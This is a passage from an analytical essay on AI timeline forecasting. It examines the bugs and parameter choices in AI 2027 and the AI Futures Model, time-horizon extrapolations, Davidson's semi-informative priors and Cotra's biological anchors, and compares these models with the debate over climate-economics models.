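speed = 1 + (m0 − 1) × ((mf − 1) / (m0 − 1))^(p / pf)

The published rule gave a speed of 3.06 halfway to the superhuman coder, while the intended rule gives 1.87 and never falls below 1. Fixing the bug alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

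The group then collected six people's estimates of how much past AI systems had sped up research and found that the corrected rule roughly matched them. But these estimates were guesses about the past, so the match shows mainly that the rule fits what forecasters believe. The correction also improved the superexponential curve's fit to past time horizons and worsened the exponential curve's fit. The group called the improvement partly luck, because it hadn't run this test before publication, and said the test would have revealed the bug.

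### Where five years came from

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project compared its new model with the old one, using Lifland's median settings. The old model's superexponential version had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model put it in December 2031. The group divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
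| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input | 1 year |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time-horizon growth | 1 year |

The two years in the top row came partly from lower estimates of uplift. Half of that reduction came from the bug, and the rest came from a more cautious rule for the years before the superhuman coder.

The other cause was a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model assumed that permanently doubling research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, so six years of software progress would take three. In the growth equation, the extra growth gradually fades because the problems get harder. If the return is 1 and other inputs grow steadily, permanently doubling effort eventually makes software only twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been. When software efficiency triples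 every year, that is a lead of about eight months.

Only about 0.6 years of the shift came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old settings had predicted. Most of it came from changes in how the group modeled research. A Monte Carlo simulation of the old model couldn't have revealed the error in how it treated research, because every run would have used the same faulty rule.

### Can labour replace compute?

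Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by greatly increasing compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu compared changes in the ratio of compute to staff with changes in the ratio of wages to compute prices, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

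Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. Their second estimate allowed for the possibility that researchers may need to test ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones. As those models grow, each test takes more compute, so cheaper chips don't necessarily allow more tests. When they measured research compute by the number of such tests it could run, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

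The two estimates therefore support opposite conclusions about whether AI could accelerate its own development without more chips. Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right, and neither estimate has a firm basis. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which makes the ratio of research to training compute 27 times as high as Whitfill and Wu assumed.

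A wrong ratio would matter little if it had stayed the same over time, but nobody has shown that it did. The assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate because it holds the number of large-scale tests constant every year, even though Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure the effect of that number. They acknowledge that the result could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

They also report that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but one did not. When they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. This is slightly below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements, and the margin of error includes 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, again with a wide margin of error. The study therefore gives modellers little reason to prefer a high σ to a low one.

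Even a reliable estimate from past data might not apply to AI researchers. If researchers could learn as much from tests a thousandth of the size, the same compute would be enough for 1,000 times as many useful tests. A fixed advantage of this kind wouldn't change the conditions for acceleration, but one that kept improving might. This is close to what "better research taste" means in the AI Futures Model.

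### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether a gain in capability leads to enough new research to produce another gain of the same size, which let them avoid having to know the full equation for research effort. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. One more point on the index takes roughly 15% more effective compute. If a point raises research effort by 15% and the return to research is 1, software efficiency eventually rises by about 15% too, which is just enough to add another point. The loop sustains itself if each point raises research effort by more than 15%, and each gain is smaller than the last if the rise is less than that.

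Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how much uplift grows per point by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear uplift. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% per point, so the researchers concluded that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. The engineers would have had to report roughly a tenfold uplift to reach 15% per point.

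A loop below the threshold can still bring AGI closer. At 9% per point, a gain in software efficiency leads to a further gain about 0.56 times as large, then one 0.32 times as large, and so on. The gains eventually total 2.3 times the original. The calculation doesn't include how long this takes, which matters for a forecast.

The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast software efficiency has been growing. The estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because they cover different parts of AI development. The table shows the threshold under some of these estimates, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

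| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the threshold falls below 9%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But that also assumes the fourfold uplift is accurate, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. Speeding up engineering tasks also doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount. If the true uplift were twofold, the figure would be about 4% per point, below every threshold in the table.

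The average could also hide a recent increase. If all of the fourfold uplift had come with the latest eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 18% per point, above the 15% threshold. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues couldn't fully account for this because they found no data on what companies spend on running AI for research. Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak is reasonable, but the available numbers don't establish it firmly.

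Even a feedback loop above the threshold might produce only a short burst of growth. Suppose training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cut that step's compute to zero, the total would fall by only half. Some algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, in which case further software progress would require more chips.

Progress could also speed up mainly on tasks with easily checked results, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. AI could then become much better at improving training software without getting much closer to doing almost all cognitive work. A model of AI research needs a further rule to turn faster research into a date for AGI, and the AI Futures Project describes its own rule as very rough.

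## Whether a model can be tuned to give any date

One way to test whether a timeline model can give any date is to put only values that forecasters have defended into the basic formula and see how far apart the results are. The starting level is the 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported for Anthropic's Mythos preview in May 2026. Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder is 1.5 months and Lifland's is 10 years, or about 250 and 20,000 hours at 167 working hours a month. The doubling time is either 89 days, METR's estimate for models since 2024, or 207 days, which is close to the seven months in its original paper.

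### Four dates from the basic formula

The middle two rows of the table use these thresholds. The first row uses the lowest value in either forecaster's 80% range, and the last row uses the highest.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 2.4 | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| 1.5 months | 6.3 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
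| 10 years | 12.7 | June 2029 | July 2033 |
| 1,200 years | 19.6 | February 2031 | June 2037 |

The four dates in the middle rows range from November 2027 to July 2033. They are dates for automated coding, and AGI requires much more. METR fitted both doubling times to 50% horizons, while the starting level and thresholds are for 80% horizons. This probably doesn't distort the range much, because the best 80% horizon doubled about every 117 days between early 2025 and May 2026. At that pace, it would reach the two middle thresholds in May 2028 and May 2030, both within that range.

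Getting a very different date from the formula is harder than critics suggest. With Lifland's 10-year threshold, the formula gives 2050 only if the horizon takes 22 months to double, more than three times the longer doubling time in the table. If the doubling time stays at 207 days, getting 2050 would require a threshold of more than five billion working years. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold by January 2027 would require a doubling every 38 days. As long as growth is steady, the strong version of the criticism is wrong, because the inputs that forecasters have defended give dates spread over about a decade.

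### Changing the shape of the curve

Steady growth is an assumption too, and relaxing it has much larger effects. The next table changes the growth rule but keeps the same starting level, thresholds and doubling times. The ceilings in the last two rows are arbitrary.

| Growth rule | 1.5 months, from 89 days | 10 years, from 89 days | 1.5 months, from 207 days | 10 years, from 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
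| Each doubling takes 20% less time | April 2027 | July 2027 | June 2028 | January 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | July 2027 | February 2028 | February 2029 | July 2030 |
| Steady | November 2027 | June 2029 | December 2029 | July 2033 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | May 2028 | January 2032 | January 2031 | August 2039 |
| Levels off at 300 hours | July 2028 | Never | May 2031 | Never |
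| Levels off at 200 hours | Never | Never | Never | Never |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the gap between the earliest and latest dates shrinks from more than five and a half years to three years. With a 20% reduction, it shrinks to 21 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the gap grows to 11 years. The AI 2027 modellers gave a slowdown of some kind a 10% chance.

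A ceiling on the time horizon can leave a model with no date at all. With an 89-day doubling time, AI reaches Jurkovic's threshold in July 2028 if the ceiling is 300 hours, but never reaches it if the ceiling is 200 hours. Today's measurements can't be used to distinguish between the two, because either ceiling would have lowered the present horizon by less than three minutes.

Forecasters therefore have much more freedom in choosing a model's form than in choosing its parameters, although the distinction depends partly on how the model is written. Steady growth is the special case of accelerating growth in which each doubling takes 0% less time than the last. A forecaster who uses a plain exponential has set that number to exactly zero, with no uncertainty, and may not have noticed. The AI 2027 team did notice, and one of its forecasters wrote in a reply to *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that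 they had originally given accelerating growth the same weight as steady growth.

### A forecast built on 64 years of failure

Models that ignore AI capabilities also depend on judgement. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts with a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has failed N times in a row, the rule puts the chance that it fails again at (N + 1) / (N + 2). By the end of 2020, researchers had been trying to build AGI for 64 years, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that founded the field. If each year without AGI counts as one failure, the chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81. Almost everything cancels, which leaves 65/81, or 80%. That gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

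Davidson thought this far too high, because the rule assumes that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. He replaced the 50% with an adjustable chance of 1 in X. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the calculation simplifies to:

chance of AGI by 2036 = 16 / (X + 79)

If X is 300, the answer is 4%. He favoured values between 100 and 1,000, which give answers from 9% down to 1.5%, and thought values below 50 or above 3,000 would be hard to defend. To choose X, he considered how often scientists had succeeded at other ambitious but feasible goals, and how often a technology had transformed work and society.

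The 64 years of failure, the model's one solid observation, have surprisingly little effect on the result. If research had only begun in 2021, the 79 in the formula would be 15, and with X at 300 the answer would be 5.1% instead of 4.2%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on X. Davidson drew a similar conclusion, writing that anyone who gives a probability below about 5% must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

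Another choice is what counts as a trial. It could be a year, a given percentage growth in the total work done by AI researchers, or a given growth in the compute used to train the largest systems. Research work and compute were both growing fast, so defining a trial by either one would fit more trials into the years before 2036 than counting each year as a trial.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
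|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his final estimate, Davidson gave each definition a starting weight of 30% and gave 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The result was 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%. He set the weights by intuition. He sometimes constrained the inputs to fit his view of what a reasonable answer would be. Constraining the inputs this way is a sensible check for absurd ones, but it means that the 8% partly restates opinions he already held and isn't independent evidence against different opinions.

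Even so, this model limits the answers a user can get. X can't be less than 1, so the calendar-year formula never gives more than 20%, however optimistic the user is. To get a higher figure, the user has to change what counts as a trial or when the counting starts, and other people can see and dispute those changes.

### Fixed inputs and unused fits

The AI 2027 code held two inputs constant: the starting horizon and the 10% reduction in each doubling time. The starting horizon matters little, but raising the reduction to 20% brings the latest date in the table of growth rules forward by 18 months. Holding the reduction constant made the published spread of dates too narrow.

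The forecast's second method began with RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up presented a curve, fitted to past scores, that predicted with 80% confidence that AI would match the best human performance between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal checked the code and found that the simulation didn't use the curve. Each forecaster had entered a range by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

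The AI Futures Project replied that the write-up had listed these ranges and given the reason for adjusting the fitted result, which was that early 2025 had passed without a new record score. It agreed that the explanation could have been clearer and revised it. Forecasters can reasonably adjust a fitted curve, especially one that depends on a guessed ceiling. But the lack of a new record points to a later date, and Jurkovic's range was earlier than the fitted one at both ends. A reader who saw the graph could easily have thought that the test scores determined the date.

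The forecasters also guessed what the time horizon, the doubling time and the speed of AI research would be once AI had matched the best humans on RE-Bench. In titotal's reconstruction from their central values, AI then took about 18 months to handle well-specified coding projects that take people a month. Closing further gaps, such as working in larger codebases and without clear feedback, added 24.5 months. More than half of the total, before any speed-up from AI research, therefore came from direct guesses about how long each gap would take. One of these guesses was based on horizons still doubling every three months, although the model's own accelerating curve had by then cut the doubling time to little more than one month.

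The best-known graph from AI 2027 didn't come from the model either. Each doubling on its curve was supposed to take 15% less time, not 10%, and the team later found a bug in the code that drew it. The AI Futures Project apologised, but pointed out that the real model had predicted lower horizons for 2025. New measurements would have looked like stronger support for the forecast if the team had compared them with the right curve. This is a fair defence against the suspicion that the graph exaggerated the team's success, but it doesn't help readers who had been judging the model by the wrong curve.

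### Adjusting the result by hand

Forecasters often don't adopt their own model's answer. When AI 2027 came out, the two models with Lifland's settings had medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but his own median was 2030. He thought that whatever the models left out was more likely to delay the arrival of a superhuman coder than to speed it up. After the team fixed the first model's bugs and made other improvements, its median moved to November 2029, much closer to his own. This is one case, and part of the shift came from fixing coding errors, not from adding anything he had deliberately left out. Still, it gives some reason to think that experienced forecasters can sense when a model's date is too early.

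He also used his judgement to adjust the newer AI Futures Model's result after the simulation had finished, moving the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, a delay of about a year and a half. The required time horizon is one of the model's most disputed inputs, but raising it from one year to 125 years added only 14 months in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

These layers of judgement are easy to confuse. The forecasters complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in their old forecast with the median of their new model. In a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median, so this comparison makes the forecast seem to have moved later even if nobody has changed their mind. Some coverage also attributed the new model's default result to Kokotajlo,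 although that result was based on Lifland's settings.

### What the mathematics adds

In a forum discussion, a critic of AI 2027 pointed to a step that its forecasters guessed would take human researchers 2 to 15 years. The critic asked why the range was not 2 to 15 months or 20 to 150 years, and suggested that the model might give 2047, 2077 or 2177 if it used the intuitions of other well-informed people.

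The arithmetic supports the critic when a step is estimated without measurements. Multiplying the range of 2 to 15 years by ten raises its midpoint on a logarithmic scale from about 5.5 years to 55, so changing one guess could add about 50 years if AI didn't speed up the work. But the time-horizon part of the model is much less flexible. AI's time horizon would have to double only about once every 12 years for AI to reach Lifland's threshold as late as 2177. The critic also offered the alternative numbers only as possibilities, without arguing for any of them.

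When different people filled in the same forecast, they disagreed by less. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027, gave the latest date of the participants, 2032, about five years after the earliest median. People who choose to work on a forecast together probably agree more than informed people in general, so the range of reasonable opinion is likely to be wider.

The blogger dynomight raises a different objection in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*. Dynomight argues that simulations are worth building when people understand the rules a system follows and those rules have complicated consequences, as with the climate. The number of countries with nuclear weapons doesn't meet those conditions, so dynomight would trust a good forecaster who noticed that the number had risen by nine in 80 years and adjusted from that. The time-horizon method in AI 2027 extrapolates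 the trend in a single number, and nobody knows the rules that govern that number.

Instead of writing equations, dynomight drew 50 plausible continuations of the time-horizon series by hand and counted when they reached each threshold.

| Threshold | Earliest 10% | Median | Latest 10% | Curves that reach it by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | September 2028 | April 2032 | April 2039 | 94% |
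| 1 year | July 2029 | October 2034 | May 2041 | 88% |
| 10 years | March 2029 | September 2037 | January 2045 | 54% |

The dates in the last row must leave out curves that never reached the threshold. A curve has to pass one year before it reaches ten, yet the earliest tenth arrives sooner at ten years than at one. If we count all 50 curves, the median for ten years falls after the beginning of 2045, more than seven years later than the date in the table.

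The hand-drawn curves also assume a sharp slowdown. Going from the Mythos preview's horizon to one month by April 2032 would take only one doubling a year, which is much slower than any of METR's estimates. dynomight thought it plausible that companies would stop increasing their spending on training, and that may be right. But the drawing shows only the slowdown, not the reason for it, whereas a model that represents spending separately lets a reader change that part and leave the rest alone.

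dynomight recognised that a simulation could in principle track money, compute and algorithms, and the later AI Futures Model does so. The objection that the equations only extend one line is therefore weaker against the newer model. The objection that nobody knows the rules is as strong as before. Adding more equations doesn't necessarily help, and METR's Thomas Kwa has shown how few of them a forecaster may need. In February 2026 he reduced the AI Futures Model to eight parameters and got a date of around 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research and development. Since he based his version on the larger model, the similar date doesn't independently confirm it.

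dynomight's most useful point is that a flaw in the mathematics doesn't stop the measured horizons from rising. Someone who accepts that a one-year horizon would mean AGI is close has reason to expect it fairly soon unless growth slows, whatever is wrong with the code.

### The defence of modelling with guesses

The modellers reply that people still have to act on some estimate. The AI Futures Project gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. They might put the chance of AGI arriving before graduation at 10% and decide to go. Someone who refused to think about AGI would make the same decision, but they would be assuming, without saying so, that AGI is far away. The group prefers to start from an explicit model and adjust it by intuition. It compares AI 2027 to the war games that armed forces use to prepare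 for conflicts they can't predict.

titotal recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and don't end in disaster if the planner is badly wrong. The AI Futures Project agreed, but argued that this advice is hard to follow without numbers. Extreme uncertainty could mean spreading the arrival of AGI evenly over the next 1,000 years, which gives it a 1% chance in the next decade. It could also mean giving at least some weight to the short timelines of people who work at AI companies. These two readings call for very different plans. This shows that people need an estimate, but it doesn't show that they need 300 lines of code to get one.

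One can also use several models without combining them into a single date. One academic reviewer of Davidson's report objected to combining everything into one probability, because this hides how little confidence anyone should have in it. Davidson responded with a made-up example. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 points if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 point either way. Of five equally credible models, four predict that AGI is far away and one predicts that it is near. Investing is then worth 0.6 points on average, so someone who maximises the average won't invest. But not investing could turn out 2 points worse than investing, while investing could turn out only 1 point worse than not investing, so someone who wants to limit their worst regret will invest. The choice between these rules depends on a person's attitude to risk, which a timeline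 model can't settle.

The modellers' second argument is that others can find the mistakes in a published model. The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson. Correcting the problems they found, along with a few smaller changes, lowered the model's estimate of the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30% with Lifland's settings. Similarly, Kokotajlo could see that Sanders's median for the computing cost of running transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above that of GPT-4, and tell him why he disagreed.

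However, corrections can come too late. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first weeks, before most of this criticism appeared. In a more serious case from economics, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010) that rich countries with very high public debt had average growth of −0.1%, and politicians used the result to argue for spending cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin found an error and other questionable choices in the calculation, and got 2.2% instead. They could do this only because they had the original spreadsheet, and by then governments had been citing the −0.1% figure for three years.

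The modellers point out that they never claimed to know the date. Even before the corrections, Lifland's settings gave a 45% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive after 2027. titotal acknowledged that the published distributions were wide but thought they still greatly understated the uncertainty. The table of growth rules partly supports this view. A distribution that covers decades can still be too confident if it leaves out a ceiling that would prevent the milestone altogether.

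### The same dispute in climate economics

Economists have made similar arguments about integrated assessment models, which combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy. Governments have used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Robert Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that the models were close to useless for policy. He wrote that modellers could choose some of the most important inputs almost freely and had neither theory nor data to support their equations for the damage from warming.

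The discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one, affects estimates of the social cost of carbon about as strongly as the doubling time affects a timeline model. A loss of $1 million a century from now counts as $7,600 today at a rate of 5% a year, and as about $85,000 at 2.5%. In 2010 the United States government published estimates of $5 a tonne using a 5% rate and $35 a tonne using 2.5%.

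Choosing the damage equation is like choosing a growth curve. Martin Weitzman compared two versions of the equation in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012). Both put the loss from 2°C of warming at about 1% of economic output. At 6°C, one gives a loss of 8% and the other 50%. Nobody has observed an economy at 6°C, so we can't use past data to choose between them.

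Some economists proposed running Monte Carlo simulations, as timeline modellers do. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), Pindyck answered that this would achieve nothing if nobody knew which distributions or equations were right. He wanted simpler estimates based on expert opinion about the chance of a catastrophe.

Others defended the models in the same year. John Weyant, in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, argued that they help people compare policies and understand how the parts of the problem interact, even when the exact figures are unreliable. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, stressed that regulators need a figure for cost-benefit calculations, and favoured improving the models over abandoning them.

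Pindyck then tried his own alternative, a survey of experts, in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019). It produced estimates of $200 a tonne or more, with large differences between individuals. When he removed outliers and kept only the experts who were confident in their answers, the figure fell to between $80 and $100. Asking experts directly was more transparent, but the result still depended heavily on whose judgements he counted and how he combined them.

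Timeline models lack a theory connecting compute to intelligence that is as reliable as the well-tested physics in climate models. However, forecasters can check a prediction about next year's time horizons next year, while economists can't check their estimates of the damage from 6°C of warming that soon.

### Measuring which inputs matter

Pindyck's criticism and the modellers' defence are both hard to judge in general terms, but a variance-based sensitivity analysis can settle part of the argument for a particular model. The usual method, due to the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divides the variance of the results (their average squared distance from the mean) among the inputs. For an input X and a result Y, the basic measure is:

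share due to X alone = variance of (average Y for each value of X) / total variance of Y

To measure how much an input X matters, the analyst fixes X at one value, averages the results over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of X. If the averages differ a lot, X matters a lot. A second measure adds the effects that X has only in combination with other inputs.

The simple model is small enough to work out by hand. The table gives each of three inputs two equally likely values, which makes eight possible waits.

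| Input | Values | Share alone | Share including combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time at the start | 89 or 207 days | 49% | 56% |
| Threshold | 1.5 months or 10 years | 25% | 34% |
| Growth rule | Steady, or each doubling 10% shorter | 15% | 22% |

The final column adds up to more than 100% because it counts each combined effect once for every input involved. Changing one input at a time can miss these effects. For example, raising the threshold from 1.5 months to 10 years delays the estimated date by three years and seven months if growth is steady with a 207-day doubling time, but by only seven months if growth accelerates from an 89-day doubling time.

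The inputs' shares of the variance depend on the ranges the analyst chooses for them. In the version with steady growth only, the doubling time accounts for 55% of the variance and the threshold for 39%. If better data ruled out doubling times longer than 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023, the doubling time's share would fall to 24% and the threshold's would rise to 73%. Modellers can therefore use a sensitivity analysis to find which of their guesses is worth improving, but not to check whether their ranges are right.

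In a real timeline model, a single run in which AI never reaches the milestone makes the average wait infinite, so an analyst using the method has to study a different result, such as whether the milestone arrives by 2035. The method's standard formulas also assume that the inputs are independent, and in these models they often aren't. Kokotajlo, for instance, doubted that he could change the growth curve without reconsidering the threshold. The analyst can treat such inputs as a group and measure their joint share.

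The test takes little compute. A common procedure needs N × (k + 2) runs for N samples and k inputs, so a model with eight parameters and 1,000 samples would need 10,000 runs. Agreeing on the ranges takes more work. A fair test would use ranges and growth rules proposed by both critics and modellers, discard every combination that fails to reproduce past measurements, and examine the remaining dates. If those dates still run from next year to never, the strong criticism holds for that model. If they span about a decade but most of the variance comes from the threshold and the shape of the curve, only the weaker criticism holds.

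## How earlier models and forecasts have fared

Choosing between forecasters would be easier if some had a clearly better record than others. People can score predicted AGI dates that have already passed. When the date is still in the future, they can score only the model's earlier predictions, such as next year's test results or the growth of computing power.

A missed date can be only weak evidence against a forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and another gives 5%. If AGI has not arrived by then, the second forecaster will have given that outcome 1.9 times the probability that the first did (95% against 50%). Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour the second by only about two to one.

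### Forecasts from raw computing power

In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg has given 2028 as his median since 2001. All three compared computers with the brain in operations per second. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, because the dates compare well with what other people at the time would probably have said.

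The praise for these old forecasts is hard to check. Moravec's first date was wrong, and the other dates look good mainly because many forecasters now expect AGI at about the same time. If those forecasters are wrong, Kurzweil and Legg are wrong too. People also tend to remember the old predictions that still look plausible and forget the rest.

So many dates have been predicted for human-level AI that a few will fall close to the right one whatever method produced them, so a fair test has to include the forgotten predictions. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala attempted such a test in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), using 95 predictions. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to those that had already failed. Moravec's first prediction was for 22 years ahead, Legg's for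 27 and Kurzweil's for 30.

### The input that failed in biological anchors

In February 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's median of 2050 was about twenty years too late. He was comparing it with newer forecasts, not with the actual arrival of AGI. Her inputs were easier to judge because by then they could be compared with five years of data.

Cotra was close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper. She made a smaller error by not accounting for training runs getting longer. Her large error was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

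Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation later image-recognition programs needed to match AlexNet, a leading program from 2012. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress of 30% a year, which halves the requirement every 32 months, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test, while nobody yet had a transformative AI to make more efficient. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

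The table uses a simplified calculation to show how much this input mattered. It gives the year in which constant growth from 10²³ operations in 2020 reaches 3 × 10³⁴, the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Alexander says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but he gives the same number for the actual growth of physical computation, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The table therefore shows results for both 3.6-fold growth and the rate of about 2.5-fold assumed in Davidson's later model.

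| Yearly gain from better algorithms | If total expected growth was 3.6-fold | If total expected growth was 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, Cotra's assumption | 2041 | 2049 |
| 68%, Hernandez and Brown's result | 2037 | 2043 |
| 200%, the later estimate | 2032 | 2035 |
| 200%, with the other inputs also corrected | 2031 | 2031 |

Correcting the algorithmic input alone accounts for nine of the ten years in the middle column and 14 of the 18 in the last. This fits Alexander's view that one bad parameter was enough to spoil the forecast.

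Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist quoted this warning in a critique, although he mainly criticised her reliance on computer chips continuing to improve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also objected that the model used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation, which made its range of dates too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's median forecasts.

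Alexander thinks Cotra's broader assumption, that progress would be smooth and measurable in effective compute, has mostly held. One critic disagreed, pointing to systems that improve their answers by using more computation while working on a problem. The critic estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with at most about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the recent improvement therefore came from something Cotra's model didn't track. Even the AI Futures Project, whose own model relies on effective compute, wrote in August 2026 that treating training compute as the single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

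### Whether Cotra's date came before her inputs

A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten offered another explanation for the late date, which is that social pressure may have more or less settled the answer in advance. If Cotra had used the right figure for algorithmic progress, she might have changed something else until the result sounded reasonable again. The reader meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not deliberate deception. Another critic similarly argued that a person assigned a 169-page report by an organisation will quite sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock anyone there.

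Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less. He said Cotra had little room to choose a different number because she had used the only available study of algorithmic progress. This is a slight overstatement, because Cotra also cited a 2013 study by Katja Grace. That study covered mostly older kinds of software and suggested similar or slower progress, so it would not have given her an earlier date.

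The table is also evidence against the suspicion, at least for this input. Using Hernandez and Brown's result without adjusting it would have made Cotra's date only four to six years earlier, so most of the error was in the evidence she started from.

But she still had room for judgment elsewhere in the model. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, and the reader noted that she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. She attributed the changes largely to further thought and conversation, not to events in the world. The reader found it suspicious that her new date moved in the same direction as opinion around her, but conceded that she published it before ChatGPT changed the public mood. The revision shows that she could have defended a date at least ten years earlier with the same model. It doesn't show why she chose the later one, and the reader admitted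 that this suspicion is very hard to disprove.

### The Full Takeoff Model on new inputs

Davidson's 2023 model gave a median of about 2040, or 2043 according to Alexander. The AI Futures Project says that correcting some key parameters moves the median to about 2030. John Crox did such a recalculation in 2025, and his separate results show what accounts for the ten-year difference.

He first replaced the model's growth rate for effective compute, about 2.5-fold a year, with Epoch's estimate of roughly 12-fold. He then recalculated how much effective compute full automation would require. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

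| Inputs changed | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth of effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Compute needed for full automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for slower growth as training became too expensive. When he varied his assumptions, he got dates from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

The growth rate comes from measurements, but the 2.5% is a guess. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was possible and found it hard to base an estimate on evidence. Better data therefore moved the date by about five years, and most of the remaining change depended on his view of how useful AI already was. Alexander describes the 2030 result as coming from Epoch's numbers, which makes it sound better supported than it is.

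### How the AI 2027 forecasters changed their dates

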